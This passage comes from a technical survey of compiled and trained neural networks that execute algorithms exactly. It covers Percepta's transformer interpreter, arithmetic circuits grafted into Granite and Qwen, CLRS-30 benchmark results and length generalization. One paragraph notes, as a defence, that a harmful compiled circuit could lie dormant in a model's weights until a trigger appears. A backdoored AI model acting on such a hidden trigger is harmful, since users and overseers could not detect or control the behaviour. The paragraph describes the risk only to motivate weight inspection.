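The transformer has 7 layers, each with 18 of these two-number heads. According to Tzamos, it uses at most five tokens per instruction, produces more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and can run correctly for millions of steps. It ran a compiled Sudoku solver that solved a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. daily.dev also mentions a run of the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to pair two sets, such as workers and jobs.

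Tzamos writes that if the compiled solver is correct, the transformer executes it correctly. This holds only if every address and running total stays within the range that the number format represents exactly. Tzamos doesn't name the format or give a limit on memory.

On the project page for *Loom*, Turkcan complains that the post also did not fully specify where the weights came from, since it refers both to implementing the interpreter and to the model learning it. Later work partly addresses this. In *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, the blogger at austegard.com set out to validate the design and accepted the main claim. *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm* includes tests that compare the port with Percepta's original code on programs such as addition and Fibonacci numbers.

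### Arithmetic circuits inside a language model

Loom executes programs but cannot hold a conversation. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) compiled circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication into two small language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The circuits handle positive and negative integers of up to six digits, and the size of products is further limited.

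Sah added entries to each model's hidden vector and reserved them for the circuit. The vector originally had 2,560 entries in both models, and the circuit added 1,140 in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. The original weights don't read or write the new entries, so the models' other abilities hardly changed. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school word problems, Granite's score went from 73.2% to 74.2% and Qwen's from 75.6% to 76.4%.

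Normalization was a major obstacle. Before each layer, these models rescale the whole hidden vector according to its overall size, which multiplies every number in the circuit by a factor λ. This factor can vary more than 250-fold and is unknown at compile time. Sah therefore stores a constant 1 next to each value x. Rescaling turns the pair into λ and λx, whose ratio is still x. The layers have no operation for division, so the circuit approximates the ratio with a sum of up to 39 units, each tuned to a different size of λ. With exact arithmetic, the spacing between the units would cause an error of less than 0.001%.

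Rounding adds a larger error. To find a carry, the circuit compares a column total of up to 81 with thresholds such as 9.5 and 19.5, so it can tolerate an error of just under 0.5. Sah proved that the error stays below 0.15 in float32. In bfloat16, the worst-case bound reaches 1.43, and the proof covers only totals up to 28. About 1% of carries in Granite came out wrong in bfloat16, and running only the circuit in float32 fixed them. A separate circuit for division depended even more on precision, getting all 10,000 test problems right in float32 but only 56.1% in bfloat16.

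The main test had 1,200 new problems with numbers of one to six digits, 800 of them bare equations and 400 set in prose. Both grafted models ran in bfloat16.

| | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, whole number right | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| With circuit, digits from the circuit right | 99.17% | 100% |
| With circuit, whole number right | 97.08% | 99.50% |

The headline results of 99.17% and 100% count only the digits that the circuit itself produces. Once the circuit finishes, the language model resumes generating text and can make the answer wrong. For 5284 + −57, the circuit in Granite correctly wrote 5227, but the model then repeated the last two digits of 5284, so the answer read 522784. The scores also depend on the format of the question. On 3,000 problems in eight formats, they were 94.07% for Granite and 96.60% for Qwen.

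An exact circuit can lower a model's score if the rest of the model misreads its output. An earlier version of the Granite circuit wrote one digit per token, whereas Granite normally reads up to three digits as one token. On 60 word problems, the model's score fell from 41 to 22. The circuit's arithmetic was right in 18 of the 19 newly failed problems, but Granite misread the unfamiliar tokens. In one case Granite turned 64 into 6.4, and in another it followed the correct product 1250 with "Wait, that's wrong". When the circuit wrote the usual tokens instead, the score recovered to 42.

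Sah also compared the circuits with ordinary training. After fine-tuning on 12,800 arithmetic examples, Granite scored 42.2% and Qwen 61.7%. This comparison is too favorable to the circuits, because the fine-tuning made Qwen worse, down from the 73.7% that Sah reports for it beforehand. A better training recipe would surely have narrowed the gap. The result shows that this particular training failed where calculated weights succeeded, but it is little evidence of how well training can work at its best.

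### An expensive way to run a program

An obvious objection to all these systems is that they are ordinary interpreters, but very inefficient ones. At five tokens per instruction, Percepta's 30,000 tokens per second come to 6,000 instructions per second, while a desktop processor executes billions. Larger hosts are slower still. QwenPU, a processor compiled into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B, can run a tiny story-writing model as a C program, but Chawla and Dhiman estimate that the host must produce about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story. People have nevertheless built several compiled processors. *threshold computers*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes one made of simple on/off neurons that runs the output of a standard C compiler.

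Chawla and Dhiman reduced the number of host tokens per character to one by compiling a small story-writing model directly, without a processor in between. To make its arithmetic exact in bfloat16, they had to train it with on/off neurons and small integer weights. It predicts text less well than the model that QwenPU runs, with a loss of 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894. It also occupies 40 extra layers, and the combined model takes up 18.1 GB, though the host has only 0.8 billion parameters.

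The objection applies to accuracy as well as speed. Sah's comparison includes an unmodified Granite whose sums go to Python, and it scored 100%.

Defenders of compiled networks reply that everything stays inside the model. Sah argues that this matters in secure or regulated settings, where letting a model run outside code gives attackers another way in. The argument is reasonable but narrow, and the technique brings its own security risk. Sah's circuits stayed inactive on all 11,134 inputs that should not have triggered them. A harmful circuit could also stay inactive until its trigger appeared, so Sah recommends inspecting the weights of downloaded models as well as testing their behaviour. Tzamos adds that a model that executes the program itself shows every step, while an external tool returns only an answer, although an ordinary interpreter can also log its steps.

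A more ambitious reply is that developers could train a model through the program. A compiled program consists of the same operations as the rest of the network, so the training signal could in principle pass through it and teach the other layers how to use it. But the rounding that keeps a program exact also blocks this signal. Training relies on measuring how a small change in a weight would change the output, and such a change almost never affects a rounded value. Loom's test, ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t), is flat everywhere except between −1 and 0. Hard attention has the same problem, because a slightly different query usually fetches the same cell. Chawla and Dhiman trained their on/off neurons with a standard workaround, which treats each step as a slope when calculating the weight changes. Similar methods might work for a whole interpreter, but Tzamos reports no results from training through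 Percepta's.

Compiled networks are also a useful reference for judging trained ones, because researchers know in advance which algorithm a compiled network contains. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr for this purpose, for which the network's speed hardly matters.

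## Learning an algorithm's steps from examples

Researchers can also use a known algorithm to produce training data instead of weights. They run it on many small inputs, record every state, and train a network to predict each state from the one before. A network that learned this rule exactly could keep applying it on inputs that take far more steps than any training example.

### Training on traces

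Suppose x is the input and y₁, y₂, …, y_T is the algorithm's trace, the sequence of states it goes through. At each step, the network receives x and the current state yₜ and predicts the next state. The training program compares the prediction with the true yₜ₊₁ and adds up the errors over the whole trace. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with depth-first search, which explores a graph by following one path as far as it goes before backing up. A node is white if the search hasn't reached it, grey if the search is still exploring beyond it, and black once that is finished. The state also records when the search reached and finished each node. The network has to predict all of these values after the next step.

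Training usually uses teacher forcing, which means the network is given the correct state at every step, even after a wrong prediction. After training, the network has to continue from its own predictions, so one mistake can put it in a state unlike any it was trained on.

Most of these networks also pass a hidden vector for each node from one step to the next. The trace doesn't specify what these vectors should contain, so a network can use them to reach the answer in some other way.

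### Why a graph network suits Bellman-Ford

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest route from one node of a graph to every other. It stores a distance d(v) for each node v, starting with 0 at the source and infinity everywhere else. In each round, every node checks whether a neighbour offers a shorter route:

d(v) ← min( d(v), min over neighbours u of [d(u) + w(u, v)] ),

where w(u, v) is the length of the road from u to v. Take one-way roads A→B of length 4, A→C of length 1, C→B of length 2, B→D of length 1 and C→D of length 6, with A as the source:

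| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round 2, B's distance drops to 1 + 2 = 3, because the route through C is shorter than the direct road. D's distance is still based on B's old distance of 4, so it becomes 5 and is corrected in round 3. After k rounds, each node has the length of the shortest route with at most k roads. If no road has a negative length, n nodes need at most n − 1 rounds.

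A graph neural network works in nearly the same way. A small network computes a message along each edge from the states of the two nodes and the edge's length. Each node combines its incoming messages with a fixed operation, and a second small network updates the node's state. If the fixed operation is a minimum, the message network only has to learn d(u) + w(u, v), a sum of two numbers. All edges share one message network, so a larger graph doesn't require a new rule.

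If the nodes add up their messages instead, the network has a much harder task. Offers of 5 and 7 have the same total as offers of 6 and 6, but a different minimum. The network would have to learn messages from whose total it could recover the minimum, for any number of neighbours. In the experiments of Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, taking a maximum worked better than adding on every task. (A maximum can do the job of a minimum if the messages carry the negatives of the distances.)

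Even a well-matched network may learn the sum only approximately. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Nerem and colleagues that partly addresses this problem. If a graph network reaches a low enough error on a handcrafted training set, with an objective that favours weights of zero, it must implement Bellman-Ford and so works on arbitrarily large graphs. But the result doesn't guarantee that ordinary training gets the error that low.

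### Thirty algorithms from a textbook

The standard test in this field is CLRS-30, which Veličković and colleagues introduced in 2022. It contains 30 algorithms from *Introduction to Algorithms* by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, including sorting, searching, shortest paths, string matching and geometry. Networks train on 1,000 traces with 16 items or nodes each, and the test inputs have 64.

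The benchmark calls the intermediate states hints. For insertion sort on the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the hints describe these states:

A training example for insertion sort can show the list after each step: 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 → 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 → 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 → 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 → 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Each step moves the next number into its place among the numbers already sorted.

The textbook version moves each number left one place at a time. The hints leave out those moves because a graph network can compare a number with all the earlier ones at once. The answers are never numbers such as distances, because those would be ambiguous to score. For shortest paths, each node points to the node before it on the route, and the score is roughly the share of pointers that are right.

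At launch, one design scored over 90% on nearly all tasks with 16 nodes, but its average fell to 44.99% with 64 nodes. A pointer graph network had the best average, 50.84%. Its nodes exchange messages only along edges that the input or the hints mark as relevant. No design averaged more than 4% on the string-matching tasks.

Scores have risen a great deal since then:

| Network | Hints in training | Average at 64 nodes |
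|---|---|---|
| Pointer graph network (2022) | yes | 50.84% |
| Huang and colleagues (2026) | yes | 88.41% |
| FloydNet, published score (2026) | on 10 of 30 tasks | 96.64% |
| FloydNet, runs without hints (2026) | no | 94.81% |
| Mohsenvand, one network per task (2026) | no | 97.04% |
| Mohsenvand, one network for all tasks (2026) | no | 97.20% |

*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) also matches the network to an algorithm, in this case Floyd–Warshall, which finds the shortest routes between all pairs of nodes. The network keeps a state for every pair (i, k) and updates it using every possible stop j on the way from i to k. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) uses the same arrangement. This takes a lot of computation because updating every pair once involves n³ combinations for n nodes, or about 262,000 for 64 nodes and 4 billion for 1,600.

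Mohsenvand also reports an average of 97.98% from choosing a different design for each task, but made some of those choices after seeing results. With the choices as first registered, the average was 94.77%. Some results were well below the averages. For example, the one-network-per-task version got only 73% of the pointers right in depth-first search.

The best networks now learn mostly from answers alone, although Veličković and colleagues had considered hints typically crucial for larger inputs. Yu and colleagues found that removing hints improved most tasks. Insertion sort suggests a reason. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the benchmark's own baseline and tracked the two parts of its loss separately. The error on the answers fell quickly, but the error on the hints barely moved. By step 4, they could already read a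 fully sorted list out of the hidden vectors for 32 of 64 inputs, while insertion sort itself needed 14 or 15 steps. A network that compares all items at once has a faster way to sort, so the hints ask it to do extra work that the answer doesn't need. (They show only 1,000 training steps, a tenth of the benchmark's usual number, so the hint error might have fallen later.)

A high CLRS-30 score is therefore weak evidence of faithful execution. It also provides little evidence about long runs because, as Mohsenvand points out, the shortest paths in the Bellman-Ford test are only 4 to 7 edges long.

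### A hundred times the training size

In 2023, Minder and colleagues released SALSA-CLRS, which covers six graph algorithms. Networks again train on graphs with at most 16 nodes, but the test graphs have up to 1,600. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, report both the share of individual pointers that are right and the share of graphs with no mistakes at all. For the pointer graph network, the scores were:

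| Nodes | Breadth-first search: pointers | Breadth-first search: whole graphs | Shortest paths: pointers | Shortest paths: whole graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 89.5% |
| 80 | 99.8% | 88.1% | 94.2% | 3.3% |
| 160 | 99.6% | 66.3% | 92.0% | 0% |
| 800 | 98.7% | 0.2% | 87.1% | 0% |
| 1,600 | 98.5% | 0% | 84.5% | 0% |

Breadth-first search explores a graph in layers, starting with the nodes one step from the source. At 1,600 nodes, the network got 98.5% of the pointers for this search right, leaving an average of 24 wrong per graph. For depth-first search, it got only 23.1% right at that size. For eccentricity, the distance from a node to the one furthest away, it got every answer right up to 800 nodes and 83% right at 1,600.

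### Why hidden states drift

The hidden vectors in these networks can take any value within the computer's precision. At each step, the network reads a vector with a small error and writes a new one whose error may be larger. Over the short runs in training, these errors may never change an answer, so training doesn't remove them.

Mohsenvand tested a neural network on depth-first search and measured its margin, which is the network's score for a node's true parent minus its highest score for any other candidate. If the margin is negative, the network names the wrong parent. The margin was about 15 at the depths seen in training, but it fell to between −0.6 and 4.4 deeper in the search.

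On a map of 250 towns, the furthest 63 roads from the start, a correct Bellman-Ford run improves until step 63 and then stops changing. Three networks trained on Bellman-Ford that carried continuous states peaked after 2, 3 and 19 steps, when they had 53.6%, 62.0% and 89.2% of the parents right (a town's parent is the one before it on the path from the start). Running them for longer made their answers worse, and by step 80 their scores had fallen to 23.2%, 10.8% and 54.0%.

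Mohsenvand also built a version that carries only route lengths and bits between steps. The bits record the results of comparisons, such as which of two routes is shorter. All three of these networks found every parent by step 63 and later came to a complete stop. However, a fixed rule added up the route lengths, so the networks had less to learn, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bits.

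### Forcing the state back to a finite set

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning rounds the state after every step, the same remedy that protects a stored carry from noise. Each node and edge must be in one of a small, fixed number of states. Breadth-first search needs only two node states and two edge states, since a node is either reached or not and an edge either belongs to the search tree or doesn't. If an unreached node has reached neighbours, the algorithm marks its edge to the one with the smallest index and marks the node as reached.

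The design has three parts:

- Rounding: the network scores the possible states and keeps only the best one. During training, it uses a soft mixture of states that gradually sharpens, because a hard choice would block the training signal.
- Hard attention: each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour, so extra neighbours can't dilute it.
- Separate numbers: road lengths, distances and indices stay outside the network's state. They can only settle which of several equally suitable neighbours a node chooses.

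For shortest paths, the network also has to update distances. It learns whether to keep a number, increase it by one or send it to a neighbour. Ordinary arithmetic carries out the chosen operation, so the network never learns addition itself.

Training took 1,000 steps and less than an hour on one graphics processor, on graphs of at most 16 nodes. The networks then got every SALSA-CLRS test graph entirely right, up to 1,600 nodes, on all six tasks and in all five training runs. The tasks were:

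- breadth-first search
- depth-first search
- shortest paths with Dijkstra's algorithm
- Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest set of edges that connects a graph
- maximum independent set, which picks nodes that don't share an edge
- eccentricity

A single network trained on all six was also perfect. Without the rounding, the same design did no better than the older networks. Because the set of states is finite, researchers can also check every possible transition, which can extend the guarantee from the test graphs to all graphs.

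This success depends on detailed supervision. During training, the network sees the correct state at every step of the algorithm, and the original algorithm determines how many steps it runs. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried to train breadth-first search without these hints, they never got a perfect score, even on validation data. The best networks used their k states to number the layers outward from the source, instead of learning the two-state rule that works for all graphs, so they failed beyond layer k.

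*Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) found that the approach didn't generalize well to optimization problems that take too long to solve exactly and so need approximate solutions.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the design to insertion sort, this time including every one-place move. Their network labels each position with one of six roles, such as the left or right number in the current comparison. They trained it on lists of 16 numbers, and it then sorted every test list of 64 and 128 correctly. A randomly ordered list of 16 needs about 60 swaps on average and a list of 128 needs over 4,000, so the learned rule stayed correct over much longer runs.

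The network received the result of each comparison instead of learning to compare, but it still needed help determining when to start on the next number. A position can start only after the current number has settled, which may happen far away in the list. A virtual node connected to every position can pass this information on. Accuracy was 100% when the virtual node was trained with a signal indicating whether the current number had settled. Without that signal, accuracy was 0% even on lists of 16, although the network still received the correct role and number for every position at every step.

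Networks can sometimes get exact results without hints. Mohsenvand's bit-based networks trained only on answers and got every test input right on 9 of the 12 CLRS-30 tasks where only comparisons between numbers matter. Instead of hints, they had built-in comparisons and some task-specific settings.

The training examples must also include the kinds of cases that cause errors. One of the three tasks that fell short was finding strongly connected components, groups of nodes that can all reach one another. Most wrong answers involved groups that other groups lead into at several points, and small random graphs rarely contain such groups. Mohsenvand changed small graphs one edge at a time and added those on which several trained networks disagreed to the training set. The score rose from 90.02% to 97.12%.

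### A proof that training can find an exact rule

In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) avoid the problem of missing cases by training networks on the algorithm's instructions themselves. They prove that with this training, gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, produces networks that execute the instructions exactly with high probability.

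They first break the algorithm into templates, each of which looks at a few bits of the state and determines which bits to set next. To add two binary numbers p and q, each position has its own p bit, q bit and carry bit, and four templates:

- If p is 0 and q is 1, set p to 1.
- If p is 1 and q is 0, set p to 1.
- If both are 1, set the carry to 1.
- If the carry is 1, set q in the next position to 1. (In the top position, the carry stays where it is.)

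All matching templates act at the same time, and every bit that none of them sets becomes 0. For 3 + 1, or 11 + 01 in binary, the run is:

| Step | Carries | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 00 | 11 | 01 |
| 1 | 01 | 10 | 00 |
| 2 | 00 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 00 | 00 |

The answer is the top carry followed by p, which is 100 in binary, or 4. For two 10-bit numbers, the entire training set is only 40 templates, while there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible pairs of inputs. The number of examples grows with the number of bits, and therefore with the logarithm of the number of possible inputs.

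Next, they encode the templates so that no two of them overlap. In the simplest such encoding, each template has its own place in the input, which is nonzero only if the template matches. The training inputs are orthogonal, meaning that if you multiply any two of them place by place and add the products, you get 0. Orthogonality prevents what the network learns from one template from distorting its response to another in unpredictable ways. The encoding also does part of the network's work by identifying the pattern in each group of bits.

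The proof then considers networks with two layers and infinitely many hidden units. In this limit, a theory called the neural tangent kernel gives an exact formula for what a trained network outputs. The output still varies with the random starting weights, but the formula gives its mean and its spread. For a bit that should be 1, the mean is

w₁ + m·w₀,

where w₁ is the positive contribution of the matching template, w₀ is a small negative contribution from each template that doesn't match, and m is the number of non-matching templates that would set the same bit. The mean is positive as long as m is less than −w₁/w₀. For addition, this ratio is at least 4 and m is at most 1. For a bit that should be 0, no matching template sets it, so the mean cannot be positive. Rounding positive values to 1 and all others to 0 therefore gives the right state.

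A single network's output can land on the wrong side of zero by chance. So the last part of the method is to train many networks from different starting weights, average their outputs and round the average after every step. With enough networks, the probability of any error on any input at any step can be made as small as desired. The number of networks needed for addition or multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits.

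The theorem also covers rearranging bits and an instruction much like SUBLEQ, so it extends to any program that fits, with its data, in the network's fixed memory. In their experiments, however, Back de Luca and colleagues trained ensembles only to rearrange bits, using networks with 50,000 hidden units.

### The extension to graphs

A network with one fixed input vector is poorly suited to graphs, because the vector must hold the entire graph. In the 2026 extension, Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues train an ensemble on the instructions for a single node and then use it at every node of a graph network. The number of instructions depends on how many neighbours a node can have, and grows at most logarithmically with the number of nodes.

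Each node adds up its neighbours' messages, so two neighbours of the same node must write to different slots. If every node has at most D neighbours, then each has at most D + D(D − 1) = D² other nodes within two steps. D² + 1 slots are therefore enough to give every node a different slot from all the nodes within two steps of it. For D = 3, D² + 1 is 10.

The theorems cover breadth-first search, depth-first search, Bellman-Ford without negative lengths, and message flooding, in which a message spreads from neighbour to neighbour. They also cover any algorithm in which nodes with limited memory alternate between computing and exchanging limited messages. The network works through these algorithms bit by bit, so it takes many more steps than the originals. For Bellman-Ford, the guaranteed number of steps grows at least as fast as the square of the number of nodes.

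Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues could feasibly train networks only for message flooding. In the main experiment, they tested every possible tree with seven nodes, and accuracy reached 100% once the ensemble was large enough. The theory requires thousands of networks even for small settings, though fewer were enough in practice. They also used the infinite-width formula to calculate the effect of removing parts of the design. Without the special encoding, or without rounding before the nodes exchange messages, accuracy fell as the graphs grew.

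Ordinary training doesn't meet the assumptions of either proof:

- The training set contains separate instructions, written by someone who already knows the algorithm. Ordinary training uses questions with answers or, at best, complete states in which several instructions act at once.
- The encoding keeps the training inputs orthogonal. The inputs of a typical network overlap, since similar words or numbers have similar vectors.
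- The networks have two layers and are infinitely wide. Practical networks have a limited width and usually many more layers, and the formula doesn't describe how they learn.
- Many separately trained networks share each step, and a threshold rounds their average. A language model is normally a single network that carries unrounded values from layer to layer.
- The memory has a fixed size. The addition networks have to be retrained for longer numbers, and the graph networks have no guarantee if a node has more than D neighbours.

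## Inputs longer than those seen in training

A network shows length generalization if it behaves correctly on inputs longer than any in its training data. Researchers treat this as the standard test of whether a network has learned an algorithm, because an algorithm works on inputs of any length, while a network that has memorized cases or learned shortcuts that suit short inputs will usually fail beyond the lengths it was trained on. The test is also easy to run, since an ordinary program can generate long inputs and their correct answers.

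### The Neural GPU and the long carry

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) reported an early success with a network called the Neural GPU. It stores the input in a grid of cells, each holding a short list of numbers. At every step, each cell computes new numbers from its own and its neighbours', using the same weights everywhere. The network runs for n steps on an input of n symbols, so the same network can handle inputs of any length.

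They trained it to add binary numbers of up to 20 bits and compared it with two recurrent networks. The best runs got these shares of test sums entirely right:

| Bits per number | Neural GPU | Recurrent network with a stack | Recurrent network with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

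The Neural GPU also multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without error. However, each result came from a search over 729 training runs, and usually only a few of them generalized that far.

A year later, *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) reported errors that random tests had not revealed. Networks trained on 20-digit numbers got more than 99% of much longer random sums entirely right, but they failed far more often when a carry had to pass through many columns.

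In random decimal sums, a carry almost never passes through 20 columns in a row. A column passes an incoming carry along only if its two digits sum to 9, which 10 of the 100 possible pairs do. The probability is therefore 1/10 for one column and 10⁻²⁰ for a given run of 20. A 100-digit sum has 81 places where such a run could start, so the probability that it contains one is below 10⁻¹⁸. In a billion random 100-digit sums, the chance of finding even one such run is less than one in a billion. In binary, half of all pairs pass a carry along, so the probability for a given run of 20 is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

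Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder from 1,121 random starting points and measured the carry length at which each resulting network failed half the time. This limit was 7 to 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 for another 5.5%, with the best reaching 112. Only about 4 in a million random 100-digit sums have a carry that passes through seven or more columns, so even a limit of 7 barely affects the score on random tests. They roughly extrapolated that finding a network that could handle 1,000-digit carries would take 200 million training runs.

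Including sums with long carries in the training data didn't solve the problem. The networks then usually handled carries of 20 digits, the longest that 20-digit numbers allow, but not carries of 30. Multiplication had similar gaps. A network with less than 1% error on random 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2 but failed when each 2 had 99 leading zeros. One network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written this way.

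### Why transformers fail on longer inputs

Attention finds tokens by their content, so most transformers also add a code for each token's position. If every position has its own learned code, training on inputs of up to 20 tokens never adjusts the code for position 21. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, start each training example at a random position, so that short examples also train the later codes. This works up to a maximum length that the designer must choose in advance. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) claims that encoding absolute positions structurally prevents a model from generalizing to longer inputs, which is too strong when training varies the positions in this way.

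Even without position codes, a network can learn a method that works only on short inputs. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without such codes to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. The networks differed only in their initial weights, and all of them reached perfect accuracy at that length. With the second attention layer removed, some still sorted perfectly, while others got almost every list wrong. Only the networks that needed both layers could also sort longer lists almost perfectly.

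Part of the reason is that numbers are closer together in longer lists. Sixteen numbers drawn at random from 1 to 512 are about 30 apart on average, while 256 numbers are 2 apart. The one-layer method is unreliable for close neighbours, and it fails even on 16 consecutive numbers, which random training lists almost never contain. Random tests on longer lists reveal this failure because close neighbours become common, whereas long carries stay rare even in longer sums.

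When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the networks that relied on one attention layer generalized better than those that relied on more, so using more layers isn't a general sign of a better method.

Larger networks don't reliably help either. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Nogueira and colleagues (2021) in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit addition, could not add 20-digit numbers. Models trained on 30 digits did generalize to 60, but beyond a certain point more data made little difference.

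### Remedies and their reach

For arithmetic, designers can add index hints so the network can match digits by label. The units of both numbers get one label, the tens another, and so on. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that ordinary transformers struggle to generalize on binary addition without such hints. Abacus, a scheme by McLeish and colleagues (2024), puts the same information into the position codes, which give each digit's place within its own number. Their transformers trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums.

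Kraus and colleagues extend index hints to written traces. A trace often contains several values for the same item, and transformers are bad at finding the latest one in a long text. Kraus and colleagues therefore give each item its own label, called a signpost, and record every change as an old value and a new value. Suppose a cell starts at 0, and the trace records three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. The network can work out by counting that the cell now holds 1, without finding the latest entry.

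One study trained small transformers on inputs of length up to 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60. On parity, the task of determining whether a string has an even number of 1s, networks that recorded value changes generalized well to length 60, while those with ordinary traces failed. On the five-cups problem, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording value changes as well improved the results. These figures come from the three best seeds for each format, so a typical run may do worse.

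Hou, Brandfonbrener and Kakade introduce a more general kind of trace in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024). At each step, the network copies text from the previous step with a small change, much as a Turing machine updates its tape. They report robust length generalization on addition, multiplication and stochastic gradient descent, a training method that the network carries out in text. They also found length generalization on randomly generated Turing Programs, which they take as a sign that it is possible for any algorithmic task.

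Kraus and colleagues object that Turing Programs are not fully general, because they don't allow any sequence of n symbols to occur twice. Repeats make copying difficult. If a tape contains 0110 in two places, a network that finds its place by matching the last four symbols can't distinguish the two copies. Copying unchanged cells also takes more tokens than recording only the value changes, which needs a fixed number per step.

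Developers can also leave the transformer unchanged and have it generate harder training data. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model answers problems slightly longer than those it has trained on, and its answers become training data for the next round. A filter removes answers of implausible length and uses majority votes to catch other mistakes. Models that started with 10-digit addition reached 100 digits this way. But errors that get past the filter can multiply from round to round, which the paper calls an error avalanche.

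Looped models are another remedy. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trains them on final answers alone, varies the number of loops with the problem, and reports better generalization than its baselines.

### A transformer with 280 parameters

The most exact result for a looped design comes from Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*. Their network evaluates Boolean formulas, which combine 1 (true) and 0 (false) using AND, OR and NOT, and it has only 280 parameters. Each pass works out the most deeply nested brackets:

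((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)) → (1 AND 1) → 1

The network finds these brackets by keeping a running total that goes up by 1 at each opening bracket and down by 1 at each closing one, then selecting the places where the total is highest. Attention gathers the symbols within each selected pair of brackets, and a small feed-forward network looks up their value. The passes stop when no brackets remain.

Ito and colleagues trained the network from random weights on Boolean formulas nested one or two levels deep. Nine of ten runs converged, and these networks got every test formula right at depths 3 to 30, with 100 formulas per depth and up to 7,441 tokens per formula. Larger versions, with 924 and 4,416 parameters, did equally well on arithmetic modulo 10 and on ListOps, a benchmark of nested operations such as maximum and minimum. Ordinary looped transformers trained on the same Boolean formulas scored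 at least 98% at depth 2 but only 50% to 61% at depth 3, where guessing gives 50%, even though the researchers supplied the correct number of loops.

Much of this difference comes from the design, which already contains most of the algorithm. The running total, the search for its highest value and the stopping rule are built in. The model has to learn which symbols change the total, which symbols attention should gather, and a lookup table with only eight cases. (AND and OR each have three unordered pairs of inputs, and NOT has two inputs.) Formulas with a single level of nesting include all eight. The method also requires brackets around every operation, and Ito and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly support long addition with carries.

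### Predicting which tasks generalize

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed the RASP-L conjecture, which predicts that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a restricted version of the RASP language. Tasks with such programs include counting, sorting and copying a sequence without repeats. Ordinary addition, parity and copying with repeats have no known short RASP-L program, and transformers generalize poorly on all three. The paper also used the conjecture to achieve strong length generalization on addition and parity.

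Later work made the conjecture more precise with C-RASP, a language based on counting. A C-RASP program is a list of statements that are true or false at each position in a string. A statement can check the current symbol, combine earlier statements with "and" and "not", or compare counts. Each count is the number of positions so far, including the current one, where an earlier statement is true. The following program, simplified from an example by Yang and colleagues, checks whether brackets match:

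1. The number of "(" so far is at least the number of ")".
2. The number of positions so far where line 1 is false is 0.
3. Line 2 is true, and the numbers of "(" and ")" are equal.

On the string "())(", it gives:

| Position | Symbol | "(" so far | ")" so far | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | true | true | false |
| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | true | true | true |
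| 3 | ) | 1 | 2 | false | false | false |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | true | false | false |

The program's answer is the value of line 3 at the last position. The string has two brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because the third symbol is a closing bracket with no matching opening bracket before it. The program has two layers because line 2 counts positions using a statement that contains counts.

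*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. Roughly, this learner receives every input up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits them all. If a C-RASP program solves the task, the transformer it picks also works on longer inputs once the training length is large enough. The theorem doesn't specify that length or cover ordinary training by gradient descent. In experiments, however, the existence of a C-RASP program for a task has been a good predictor of whether transformers generalize to longer inputs.

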